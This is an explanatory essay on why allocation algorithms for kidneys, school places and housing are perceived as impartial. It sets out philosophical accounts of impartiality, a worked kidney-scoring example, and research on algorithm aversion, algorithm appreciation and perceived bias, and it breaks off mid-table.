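# Why allocation by algorithm is perceived as impartial, and when that is wrong

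## What it means for an allocation rule to be impartial

Hospitals, school districts and housing agencies allocate scarce goods that they do not sell to the highest bidder, such as donated kidneys, places at popular schools and flats at below-market rents. Many of them use an allocation algorithm, a fixed procedure, usually run by computer, that decides who receives a scarce good or in what order people are offered it. There are several kinds. A point formula scores applicants and ranks them by score. A matching procedure assigns applicants to schools or programmes using the applicants' ranked preferences and each institution's admission rules. A random draw orders people by chance. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also be used to choose among candidates described to it, but it is a borderline case of a fixed procedure because it may give different answers to the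 same question.

Experiments confirm that many people expect a computed ranking or draw to have no favourites. This is understandable, since a clerk may have a relative on the list, while software has no personal ties. It is harder to say what would make such a procedure impartial, because the word "impartial" has more than one sense.

### Impartial in what respect, and toward whom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from a purely formal notion, in which a choice is impartial if some property of the people concerned has no influence on it. The philosopher Bernard Gert gave a more exact definition. He held that a person is impartial in a given respect, toward a given group, if what she does in that respect is not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose by it. Calling a decision impartial therefore requires specifying both the respect and the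 group. The encyclopedia gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial between her children by caring for them without regard to merit, even though she prefers them to everyone else's children, and also be impartial between the job candidates by judging them on merit.

The formal notion is too weak to establish whether an allocation is fair. A hospital that ranked kidney patients by shoe size would be impartial between rich and poor, but it would put most men ahead of most women for no medical reason. John Stuart Mill's version comes closer to what people want. He held that impartiality, as an obligation of justice, means deciding a case only on the considerations that ought to influence it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this circular, because one has to know already which considerations those are. The purpose of an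 allocation provides at least some independent basis for identifying them. In the sense that matters for allocation, impartiality means giving no one more or less weight for reasons that this purpose does not justify.

An impartial rule can still give people's interests unequal weight. Cottingham (2010), in *Impartiality and Ethical Formation*, describes a charge of partiality as an accusation of giving unwarranted weight to one person's interests, and adds that relevant reasons can rebut it. A transplant programme that puts children ahead of adults owes the adults such a reason, and may well have one.

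Favouritism gives particular people or groups an advantage for reasons the stated rule does not recognise. Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality* (1998), sees no automatic fault in an entrepreneur who makes his nephew a director of the family firm. But a judge who decides for her cousin, or an admissions officer who keeps a place for a friend's daughter, does wrong, because they hold the goods "in trust" for an institution and have no right to give them to favourites. A bribe or a family tie distorts what should have been a judgement on the merits.

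The test for favouritism is whether an allocation follows the stated rule, and the test for impartiality is whether the purpose behind the rule justifies it. For example, a university that gives extra points to the children of its graduates, and awards them exactly as published, shows no favouritism in this sense, but its impartiality depends on whether the purpose of admission justifies the points.

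### Consistency and the absence of a motive

Psychologists who study fairness also keep these properties apart. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed a set of criteria by which people judge whether a procedure is fair, and he framed them, as Colquitt notes in *Organizational Justice* (2012), for decisions about allocating resources. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), lists six:

- consistency: similar treatment and outcomes across people, or over time, or both
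- suppression of bias: the procedure prevents favouritism and other outside biases
- accuracy: the decisions are of objectively high quality
- correctability: people can get unfair or mistaken decisions put right
- representation: the people affected have a part in the process
- ethicality: the process accords with general standards of fairness and morality

Consistency means applying a rule the same way to everyone, whatever the rule contains. It is listed separately from the suppression of bias. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) cite a related version by Leventhal, Karuza and Fry that also separates acting consistently from acting without self-interest. Each property can occur without the others. A tired referee with no reason to favor either team may still give different decisions for the same foul, and a landlord who turns down every applicant from one district is consistent but biased.

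People seem to care a lot about consistency when they judge fairness. Tyler reviews four studies of Leventhal's criteria, all of which found that consistency was the main standard people used, and one of which found that sameness across people mattered more than sameness over time. But when he interviewed 652 Chicago residents about a recent experience with the police or the courts, he found that seven considerations independently contributed to their judgements of fairness, including bias but not consistency. Perhaps this is because a driver seldom learns how the officer treated the next driver. An applicant who can see a published ranking can compare more easily, which would make consistency more salient in allocation than in a traffic stop.

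Some evidence also suggests that people can distinguish consistency from impartiality but tend to give related judgments of the two. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, surveyed directors of Australian nursing homes about the government teams that inspected them. About 84% agreed that the teams had shown no bias against them because of race, sex, age or similar characteristics, but only 51% agreed that the teams were "pretty consistent". The answers on consistency and impartiality were still related closely enough to combine in a single scale with three other facets of fairness. Accuracy did not fit the scale, although the researchers measured it differently, by asking whether directors agreed with their ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite compare consistency to reliability in a scientific instrument and accuracy to validity. For example, a kitchen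 scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is reliable but not valid.

### The step that fails

The common argument for trusting a computed ranking is that the system producing it has no favourites, because it applies the same rule to everyone and has no interests of its own.

Both premises, that the rule is the same for all and that the machine is indifferent, are often true. Together they support the conclusion that nobody bends the rule for a friend when applying it, which is valuable. But "no favourites" in the fuller sense also requires that the rule give weight only to what the purpose of the allocation justifies, and this does not follow from the two premises. The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, rightly distinguishes whether someone applies a rule impartially from whether the rule's content can be justified from an impartial standpoint.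 On his account, an agent fails to apply a rule impartially only if partiality at least sometimes guides her in conflict with the distinctions that the rule makes pivotal. A computer running a point formula passes that test almost automatically, but the content of the formula is still open to question.

A rule can treat people equally without treating them as equals, in Ronald Dworkin's phrase. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a court gives every accused person a year in jail, guilty or innocent. A computer could apply that policy without malice, and everyone would get the same sentence, but the policy would ignore what each person had a right to.

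A machine has no interests of its own, but this does not guarantee impartial allocation, because people who do have interests choose the criteria, enter the data and act on the output.

### Three patients and one kidney

Suppose a hospital has one kidney that would suit any of three patients. It scores them on how long they have waited and how many extra years of life a transplant is likely to give them. (The formula used to rank patients in the United States has more terms.) One version of the score gives two points for each year of waiting and one for each expected extra year of life, and another reverses the weights.

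| Patient | Years waited | Expected extra years of life | Score if waiting counts double | Score if benefit counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 17 | 19 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 16 | 26 |

If waiting time counts double, patient A gets the kidney and patient C comes last, but if benefit counts double, C gets it and A comes last. Both rankings are consistent, and the computer gains nothing from either.

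The hospital has to decide how many years of expected life a year of waiting is worth. A ranks above C if the answer is more than one and a third, and below C if it is less. Doctors can estimate how long each patient would live with a new kidney, but they cannot determine from medical data alone what a year of waiting is worth. That is a value choice, meaning a decision about what should count and how much.

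Patient B can never come first if the hospital adds weighted scores for years waited and years gained, whatever the weights. On average, A and C have waited five years and would gain eight, while B has waited five and would gain seven, so at least one of the other two always scores higher than B. If the hospital multiplies the two numbers instead, which helps patients who do reasonably well on both counts, B wins with 35 against 32 for A and 24 for C. By choosing addition because it was simpler, the designer ruled B out before setting any weights.

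Which of these rankings is impartial may depend on the programme's purpose. If the purpose is to take people in turn, the case for A is strong, and if it is to gain as many years of life as possible, C should have the kidney. Many real programmes have both purposes, and then more than one set of weights may be defensible. People who sincerely try to be impartial can also disagree about what impartiality requires, as William Godwin and John Taurek did. Godwin argued in 1793 that if a palace were on fire and only one person could get out, justice required saving Archbishop Fénelon before a chambermaid, even if she was one's own mother, because his writings would benefit thousands. Taurek, writing in 1977, denied that the goods of separate people add up to a larger total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others.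 On that view, she shows equal respect by flipping a coin, since this gives each of the six an even chance. As an allocation algorithm, Godwin's view would be a formula that gives heavy weight to usefulness to society, and Taurek's would be a random draw. Cottingham argues that an impartial spectator who wanted only to maximise human welfare might even decide that some people's lives hardly mattered.

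Suppose, finally, that the official who set the weights is C's brother, and that he doubled the points for benefit because he had seen the list. The program would be identical to one that a committee had chosen in good faith, so an auditor who read only the code would find nothing wrong. To discover the bias, she would have to ask who chose the weights, when, and what they knew at the time.

### Five points of entry

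The weights are one of five points at which partiality can get into an allocation. The same patients can illustrate the rest.

1. Who is eligible. A fourth patient, D, has waited ten years, and would have beaten A in the version where waiting counts double. D's clinic never referred him. He is not on the list, and nothing in the ranking shows that anyone is missing.
2. What counts, and how much. This includes whatever the designers left out, since leaving a criterion out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.
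3. The order of the steps. Say there are two kidneys, waiting counts double, and the hospital reserves one kidney for rural patients, who happen to be A and C. If it assigns the reserved kidney first, A takes it and the open one goes to B, the next on the list. If it assigns the open kidney first, A takes that one and the reserved kidney goes to C. No score has changed.
4. The data. C's twelve extra years are an estimate. If the true figure is eight, C's score in the version where benefit counts double falls from 26 to 18, and B, with 19, should have had the kidney.
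5. Whether anyone follows the result. A coordinator can skip A and offer the kidney to C, and the ranking on file will still be flawless.

Favouritism in the strict sense is easiest to practise by falsifying the data or departing from the result, because one person acting alone can enter a false date or skip a name without changing the published rule. Eligibility rules, weights and the order of steps usually apply to whole classes of people, and any partiality in them is visible, at least to those who know how to read them.

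With a lottery, nobody has to make the hard judgment that one applicant deserves the good more than another, but somebody still has to decide who is eligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons, Bill or Phil, will inherit an heirloom, after promising it to Phil several times. The toss is impartial, but many would say it is the wrong sort of impartiality because it ignores Phil's claim. It also gives no chance to anybody the parent excluded beforehand. Giving everyone in the pool the same chance is a value choice too, though often a good one, especially when the applicants' claims are about equal or nobody can measure the differences.

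### What a written rule is good for

None of this is a reason to return to unaided human judgement. A committee that picks patients by discussion also has an eligible pool, an order of business, data of uneven quality and weights of some kind, but its weights are unwritten and may change from morning to afternoon. If the hospital had relied on a panel's overall impression, nobody could have worked out that B never wins.

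Critics can inspect a written rule before it is used. They can run it on invented applicants, change one fact about them and see whether the ranking changes. A written rule also leaves less room for personal favours. An official who wants to help a friend has to falsify an entry, override the result or get the rule changed for everyone, and each of these can leave a trace that a quiet word in a meeting would not. On Cottingham's account, officials hold such goods in trust, so a procedure that makes breaches of that trust easier to detect has a moral advantage as well as an administrative one.

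Of Leventhal's six criteria, a fixed rule run by computer meets consistency more or less by construction and bias suppression in part. The other four depend on arrangements around the computer, such as whether patients can appeal or help set the weights. A fixed rule can also be less accurate. Tyler cites an argument from research on criminal sentencing that magistrates can fit a punishment to the individual only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. A point formula is similarly limited when a patient's circumstances are ones its designers did not foresee. The advantages of a written rule also apply only when someone has written and published one. A language model asked to choose between A, B and C has no table of weights that a patient could read, so a critic can only infer the weights from its answers to many cases.

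## When people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's

People may trust a computed ranking because they think a computer has no favourites, or because they think it is better at the task. Psychologists have studied the second reason far more than the first, and their two best-known findings seem to contradict each other. One is algorithm aversion, a preference for a person's advice or decision even when an algorithm performs as well or better. The other is algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice or decisions to a person's, or give them more weight. Both effects are real, and which one appears depends largely on what people have seen the algorithm do, whose judgement it is compared with, and what kind of decision it makes.

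### Losing confidence after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies on how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 participants at the Wharton School acted as admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of several real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's rank among classmates on a mix of grades, peer respect and career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

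The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how far off they had been. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, with the same feedback. A third made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

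The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But participants who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not.

Two further studies, with 410 and 1,036 people online, replaced the students with American states, which participants had to rank by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were now almost twice as large as the model's, and seeing the model perform still put them off it. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts. The model did better than the human in front of 83% of them, yet as a group they were among the least likely to bet on it. (In the smaller airline study, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers set aside the few people who had seen the human win.)

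People seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. Seeing the model perform lowered their confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing a human perform lowered their confidence in the human in only one.

Inflated expectations may partly explain this. In the larger airline study, people in the control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. Those who had watched it perform expected about 15, so some of their loss of confidence was justified. But they still expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would themselves. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, seeing it perform reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

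Pride in one's own judgement does not explain the whole effect either. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to pick it. But they chose the model over a stranger more often than people in the first study had chosen it over themselves.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice under different labels and measured how far each person moved towards it. They showed participants no mistakes. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had computed the figure, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were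 true, because the algorithm only averaged 415 people's guesses.

The measure is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds and the advice is 163. If she then moves up to 152, she has covered 9 of the 20 pounds between them, so her weight on advice is 0.45. If she stops at 149, it is 0.30. The scale runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it fully, and the researchers set any score outside that range to the nearer end.

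On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from a person. The gap was similar when they predicted how songs would place in the American charts (0.37 against 0.21), and even when they predicted how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and her co-authors asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

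The word "appreciation" can mislead, because it means that people trust an algorithm's advice more than a person's, not that they trust it highly. In one experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person drawn at random from the same pool. To be as accurate as possible, they should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright and moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the individual's. On average, they moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the individual's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but underused its advice by a larger margin.

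The preference for algorithmic advice also depended on who received it. Seventy professionals in American national security, who made forecasts at work more often than lay people did, gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people, who gave it more weight.

The two sets of findings are largely compatible. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not yet seen any errors either preferred the model or had no clear preference. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without the practice rounds, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own estimate. So people start out fairly willing to rely on an algorithm, though less so when the alternative is their own judgement, and they become less willing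 after seeing it err.

Most people on a waiting list have no way of checking the algorithm's record. A patient passed over for a kidney will not find out how long she would have lived with it. Logg and colleagues make a similar point about hiring and dating, where choosing one person rules out learning how the other would have turned out. Initial trust in an allocation algorithm may therefore last for years whether or not it is justified, and a single well-publicised error could then badly damage it.

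### When the algorithm decides about people

The participants in these experiments could choose whether to use a forecast, but applicants for a flat or a school place have no such choice about the decision they receive. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, studied a case closer to theirs, in which an algorithm manages people at work.

In 2016 Lee asked 228 Americans online to each read about one decision affecting a worker or job applicant. Each of the four scenarios had two versions, one in which a manager made the decision and one in which an algorithm did. Two of the tasks were assigning maintenance work in a factory and calling in café staff according to expected customer numbers, which Lee said called for mechanical skills. The other two were picking job applicants for interview and evaluating call-centre staff from the content and tone of their calls,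 which she said called for human skills. In a small pilot, people thought algorithms would be slightly better at the first pair and managers better at the second.

Readers rated how fair the decision was, and how far they trusted the decision-maker to decide well, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Task | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
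| Scheduling café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing interviewees | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, while those in the last two are large. People thought an algorithm much less fair in hiring and evaluation. Lee had expected the opposite, because she reasoned that these tasks leave more room for personal bias.

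People's reasons help to explain this. Those who approved of a manager's decision tended to cite the manager's authority and experience, while those who approved of an algorithm's decision said that it followed rules, treated everyone alike or had no bias. In the hiring scenario, a couple of readers mentioned that an algorithm would not be swayed by favouritism or social skills, but most objected that it lacked intuition, searched for keywords or missed qualities that are hard to measure. Both versions of the café scenario scored low mainly because readers disliked the policy of calling someone in at a few hours' notice, whether a manager or an algorithm applied it.

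Lee's experiment was small, with an average of fewer than 30 people for each version of a scenario. She also didn't tell participants how good the decisions were, so someone who called the hiring algorithm unfair may just have assumed that it would choose badly.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, tested whether the difference persists when people can see the results. They showed 179 participants ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. For some participants the predictions came from a "credit analyst", and for others from a "statistical model". After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. In every version, four of the ten predictions were wrong, each predicting that an applicant who repaid would not.

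The analyst and the model thus had identical records, but participants judged the model more harshly. At the end they rated its predictions as less fair (Cohen's d = −0.33). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Participants also found the model harder to understand (−0.41) and were less willing to see their own bank use it (−0.53). Among the written comments that the researchers could classify, 11 of the 44 on the analyst contained praise, compared with 2 of the 34 on the model.

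Ratings of the analyst and the model did not differ significantly until the first wrong prediction, after which the model's ratings fell further than the analyst's. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar pattern for confidence, but here people also thought the model less fair. The model's larger drop was clear only among participants who saw all four mistakes affect women.

Mok and colleagues conclude that people object to the algorithm itself, not just to the worse results they expect from it. This is plausible, but the experiment does not fully separate the two objections. Participants also rated the model as less accurate than the analyst (−0.27), although the two were equally accurate. This mistake may explain some of the model's lower fairness rating.

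### Two conditions for appreciation

By the mid-2020s there were enough such experiments to analyse together. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The collection includes the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg and Lee. To explain why the results disagree, they proposed a capability–personalization framework, according to which people prefer AI to humans only if two conditions both hold:

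1. They think AI is more capable than humans at the task.
2. They think the task does not require personalization, that is, attention to what is particular about the individual.

Coders rated each of 93 decision contexts on both dimensions. On average, people preferred AI in contexts that met both conditions (d = 0.27) and humans in the rest (d = −0.50). Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Diagnosing skin cancer fails the second, because AI does it about as well as doctors or better but patients want someone to consider their own case. Jackson Lu, a co-author, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people like to see themselves as unique and regard AI as working by rote.

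The first condition is unsurprising, since one would expect people to prefer whichever adviser they think is better. The second is more informative. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an average of −0.43 for tasks where AI seemed more capable but personalization seemed necessary. This is about as negative as the averages for tasks where AI seemed less capable (−0.36 where personalization seemed necessary and −0.47 where it didn't). Seeming more capable apparently does little to make people prefer an algorithm when they want individual attention.

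The framework predicts average results better than those of individual studies. Even where both conditions held, the researchers' 80% prediction interval (the range expected to contain four in five new results) ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so an individual study could still find mild aversion.

Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, when researchers measured attitudes instead of behaviour, and when each participant saw only the AI or only the human. It was stronger in countries with low unemployment, while aversion was stronger in countries where more people had higher education or used the internet. Lu suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it, but countries differ in many other ways that could produce the same pattern.

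In allocation, the same task can seem impersonal to those who do the ranking and personal to those being ranked. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who thinks of ranking CVs as routine sorting, while the applicants feel that their applications are very personal. A housing official with thousands of forms to process might differ in the same way from a family facing eviction. The official could believe that everyone should welcome the algorithm, and be wrong about the people it ranks.

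### What has changed over time

A second meta-analysis points to a milder aversion that has been shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) examined consumers' responses to AI in 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants. The average was d = −0.21, a small preference for humans. But the prediction interval in the study's accompanying statistical output is very wide, from −1.20 to 0.78, so responses to a particular use of AI may differ greatly from the average.

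In the same output, the average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. The change is clearest for cognitive responses, such as judgements of competence, which went from −0.31 to 0.02, or practically no preference. Feelings about AI and behaviour towards it also became less negative but still slightly favoured humans (−0.17 and −0.19), so people may have come to accept that AI is competent faster than they have come to like it.

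In *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from her business school, Esade, Valenzuela writes that aversion has declined especially since 2022, when tools such as ChatGPT first appeared. The evidence for that date is thin. The papers in the analysis were all out by 2023, so few of their experiments can have taken place after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The analysis also groups everything from 2020 onwards together. It shows that aversion was falling before most people had used a chatbot, but it cannot show how people react to the far more capable systems of 2026.

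Two of the results are relevant to allocation. Responses to AI were more negative in social welfare (−0.40) and in law and public safety (−0.45) than in business operations and management (−0.12), although the welfare figure is based on only 15 effect sizes. People also preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01). This may partly explain why the earlier experiments had different results, since Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary participants, while Lee compared it with a manager and Mok and colleagues with a credit analyst. People may therefore resist an algorithm more when it replaces an experienced transplant doctor than when it replaces a junior clerk.

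The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew by far the most negative responses (−0.83, from 13 effect sizes). This disagreement matters little here because allocation algorithms seldom have bodies, but it is a reason to be cautious about the finer-grained results in both analyses.

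### Trusting the answer and trusting the motive

Most of this research measures whether people find an algorithm accurate, rely on it or like it, rather than whether they think it is impartial. Dietvorst and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, as did Logg and colleagues in most of their experiments. A participant who suspected that the model was unfair to certain students would still have had good reason to bet on it if it forecast well. Mok and colleagues note that research on algorithm aversion typically concerns situations where performance matters most.

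In allocation, people can easily hold one of the two beliefs without the other. Patient A in the earlier kidney example could accept every survival estimate and still object to the weights. A housing lottery forecasts nothing, so it can't be accurate or inaccurate in the sense these experiments measure, and weight on advice doesn't apply to it. People can only trust that nobody has rigged it and that its rules are fair.

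Lee and Mok asked about fairness in general terms, and people can have different things in mind when they answer. One of Lee's readers wrote of the café schedule that "the algorithm is probably more impartial than a person would be", but added that it might be unfair to an employee under unusual stress. Another thought a computer would be completely unbiased in evaluating calls but might misread a joke. Of Leventhal's criteria, both readers thought the algorithm met bias suppression but doubted its accuracy. Someone can therefore give an algorithm a low fairness rating while firmly believing that it is impartial.

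People may also sometimes value a machine for its indifference. In *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, a meta-analysis of travellers' responses, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that aversion to AI weakens or even reverses in highly embarrassing situations, where it helps that AI does not judge anyone. But avoiding judgement is a different benefit from having an equal claim to a scarce good.

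Of the founding experiments, those by Dietvorst and colleagues came closest to the subject of impartiality, because they included exploratory questions comparing the model with a human forecaster. In all four studies with these questions, participants rated the model as better at weighing information consistently. They rated the human as better at treating each case individually when the forecasts were about students, but not when they were about states.

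## Why people expect an algorithm to have no favourites

When researchers ask directly, people generally say they expect an algorithm to be more impartial than a human, but many would still rather have the human decide.

### More impartial, but less popular

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments that researchers in Dublin, Vancouver and Dunedin published in 2022. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

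In the first experiment, 119 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies that both considered their qualifications, experience and skills. At one, an experienced human resources manager used personal judgement to decide whom to hire. At the other, an AI program decided using large amounts of data. Participants rated which procedure would be more impartial on a slider from −10 (the manager's) to +10 (the program's). The average was 4.18, a conventionally large effect (d = 0.81). Yet 77% said they would prefer the manager to decide about them.

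Self-interest seems to explain part of this. On average, participants thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one who preferred a person wrote that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". Among the minority who chose the program, 93% did so because they thought it was less biased. So people who agree that a procedure is impartial can still disagree about whether they want it, since an applicant who expects to charm the interviewer has a reason to avoid it.

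In the second experiment, 369 people chose between an explicitly biased human and an impartial program for each of four decisions, about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and a loan. In the university scenario, for example, an admissions officer preferred students of a certain race, gender, age or social class, while the program ignored all of these. Some participants learned that they had the characteristics the human favoured, others learned that they lacked them, and the rest did not know.

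When the bias would help them, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it would hurt them. Among those who did not know which way it would go, 37% chose the human and 63% the program. This last group matters most for allocation because its members had to choose a procedure without knowing whom it would favour, much as a citizen does when a city decides how to share out flats that she may need one day. But the researchers had told everyone that the program was unbiased. The result therefore shows that people value impartiality when they are unsure of their own prospects, but not how much impartiality they would expect from a real program.

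In the third experiment, 318 people imagined that they were retail managers applying for a job at a department store. Half imagined that they worked at a prestigious shop and were respected in their profession, and the other half that they worked at an insignificant shop and were looked down on. They then chose whether the store's manager or an AI would interview them. In the low-status group, 41% chose the AI, compared with 19% in the high-status group. The low-status group also said that impartiality mattered slightly more to their choice (4.03 against 3.74 on a five-point scale).

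Still, 59% of the low-status group chose the human. The likelihood of snobbery weakened the usual preference for a person but did not reverse it, as an openly declared bias did. The scenario also made low-status participants feel less qualified than the other candidates, which might have affected their choice independently of any worry about bias.

No real jobs were at stake in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that people may act differently when they are. The scenarios also didn't cover the allocation of kidneys or homes. But other research has also found that people can judge an algorithm impartial without wanting it to decide. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, with 3,121 participants in all, people thought algorithmic decisions were less biased than human ones, yet trusted them less and were less satisfied with them. The dissertation's term for this is "bias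 tolerance", because people know about human bias and disregard it.

People may give more weight to human bias when they are reminded of it. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which Florian Stoeckel and three co-authors asked people how likely they were to face discrimination in hiring from AI systems and from human recruiters. Half answered about AI first and half about recruiters first. Those who answered about recruiters first saw AI as less problematic. Surveying people only about algorithms may therefore understate how impartial they think algorithms are compared with humans.

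### Blind rules and unequal results

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) compared how people reacted to gender or racial disparities when a human had made the decisions and when an algorithm had. People were less likely to see bias in the algorithm's decisions.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli attribute this expectation to a belief that algorithms make decisions without regard to context, applying the same rules to everyone and ignoring individual characteristics. Much the same belief makes people dislike algorithms in hiring and medicine, where they want someone to consider their own case. When discrimination is possible, however, people see this as an advantage, because an algorithm that ignores an applicant's unusual talents should also ignore her race. They infer that it will treat everyone equally and is therefore less likely to be biased than a person.

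The effect appeared in the general population and also among members of stigmatised groups, who have the most to lose if the inference is wrong. It also led people to endorse more readily the stereotypes that fuel discrimination, and made them less willing to act against results that might be discriminatory. They probably endorse the stereotypes more because they believe the program is blind. Someone who sees a supposedly blind program choose mostly men needs an explanation other than bias, and the obvious one is that the men were better. If a human manager had chosen the same people, the observer might have suspected the manager of bias instead.

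*Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies in which people tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans do. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* notes that people think machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced.

There is also evidence against this. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same discriminatory thing. It is not obvious how to reconcile this with the other results, but possibly the studies asked different questions. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's participants had to work out whether an unequal result was biased at all, and their belief that algorithms apply rules blindly gave them an innocent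 explanation. That explanation fails when the action is plainly discriminatory, and people may then see the machine as entirely sexist, while assuming that a human has other traits. If so, the presumption of impartiality makes people less likely to suspect an algorithm of discrimination, but has little effect once they are sure that it has discriminated.

### Choosing who divides the money

In most of these studies people judged imaginary decisions, but *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) used decisions with money at stake. The 212 participants, nearly all students, came from the subject pool of a laboratory at the University of Hamburg and took part online. They earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired them up, showed them what each had earned, and asked each whether a human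 or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens between them. If the two disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random.

The human was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm relied on a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany had said what would be fair in each situation, and it used their answers as probabilities. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, the algorithm had a 76% chance of leaving the tokens alone and a 22% chance of splitting them equally, because those were the shares of people who had chosen each option in the survey. Participants knew that the algorithm drew on the views of several hundred people, but not how it used them.

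The participants who chose made 1,152 choices, about 63% of them for the algorithm. To test whether fear of favouritism was the reason, the researchers had asked everyone at the start which of two paintings they preferred. Earlier research had found that even a shared taste this trivial can lead people to favour their own group. Nobody learned the others' preferences in one version of the experiment, while in the other, both members of the pair and the human who might decide for them knew which painting each had picked.

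| What participants knew about the human's taste in paintings | Share of choices for the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.3% |
| It matched theirs but not their partner's | 63.4% |
| It gave no reason to favour either of them | 63.5% |
| It matched their partner's but not theirs | 64.6% |

The differences are negligible, and Chugunova and Luhan conclude that the algorithm's perceived impartiality does not explain its popularity. That seems right for this experiment, but the test was mild, because liking the same painting is a much weaker reason to expect favouritism than the declared prejudice in the university scenario. The human deciders also showed no sign of favouring their own group, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Participants did notice the threat, since they rated decisions as less fair, by about a third of a point out of seven, when the paintings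 had been revealed. Those who thought it hard for humans to be unbiased were somewhat more likely to choose the algorithm, although the evidence for this is weak.

After seeing the decisions, participants rated human ones about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's when the outcome was the same, even though most had chosen the algorithm. This small gap fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added groups that had no say in who decided.

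These results can both hold because they measure different things at different times. Participants chose a procedure before they knew what it would do, and later judged particular decisions. They also had reasons to choose the algorithm that had nothing to do with bias. It drew on the views of several hundred people, while the human was a single stranger who might have eccentric ideas about fairness. (Chugunova and Luhan doubt that this was the main reason, since people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm.)

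The algorithm also made worse decisions in one respect that participants cared about. The researchers checked each decision against four well-known principles of fairness. In a simple case where one person has earned more in every task, the principles work out as follows:

| Principle | Luck tokens | Talent tokens | Effort tokens |
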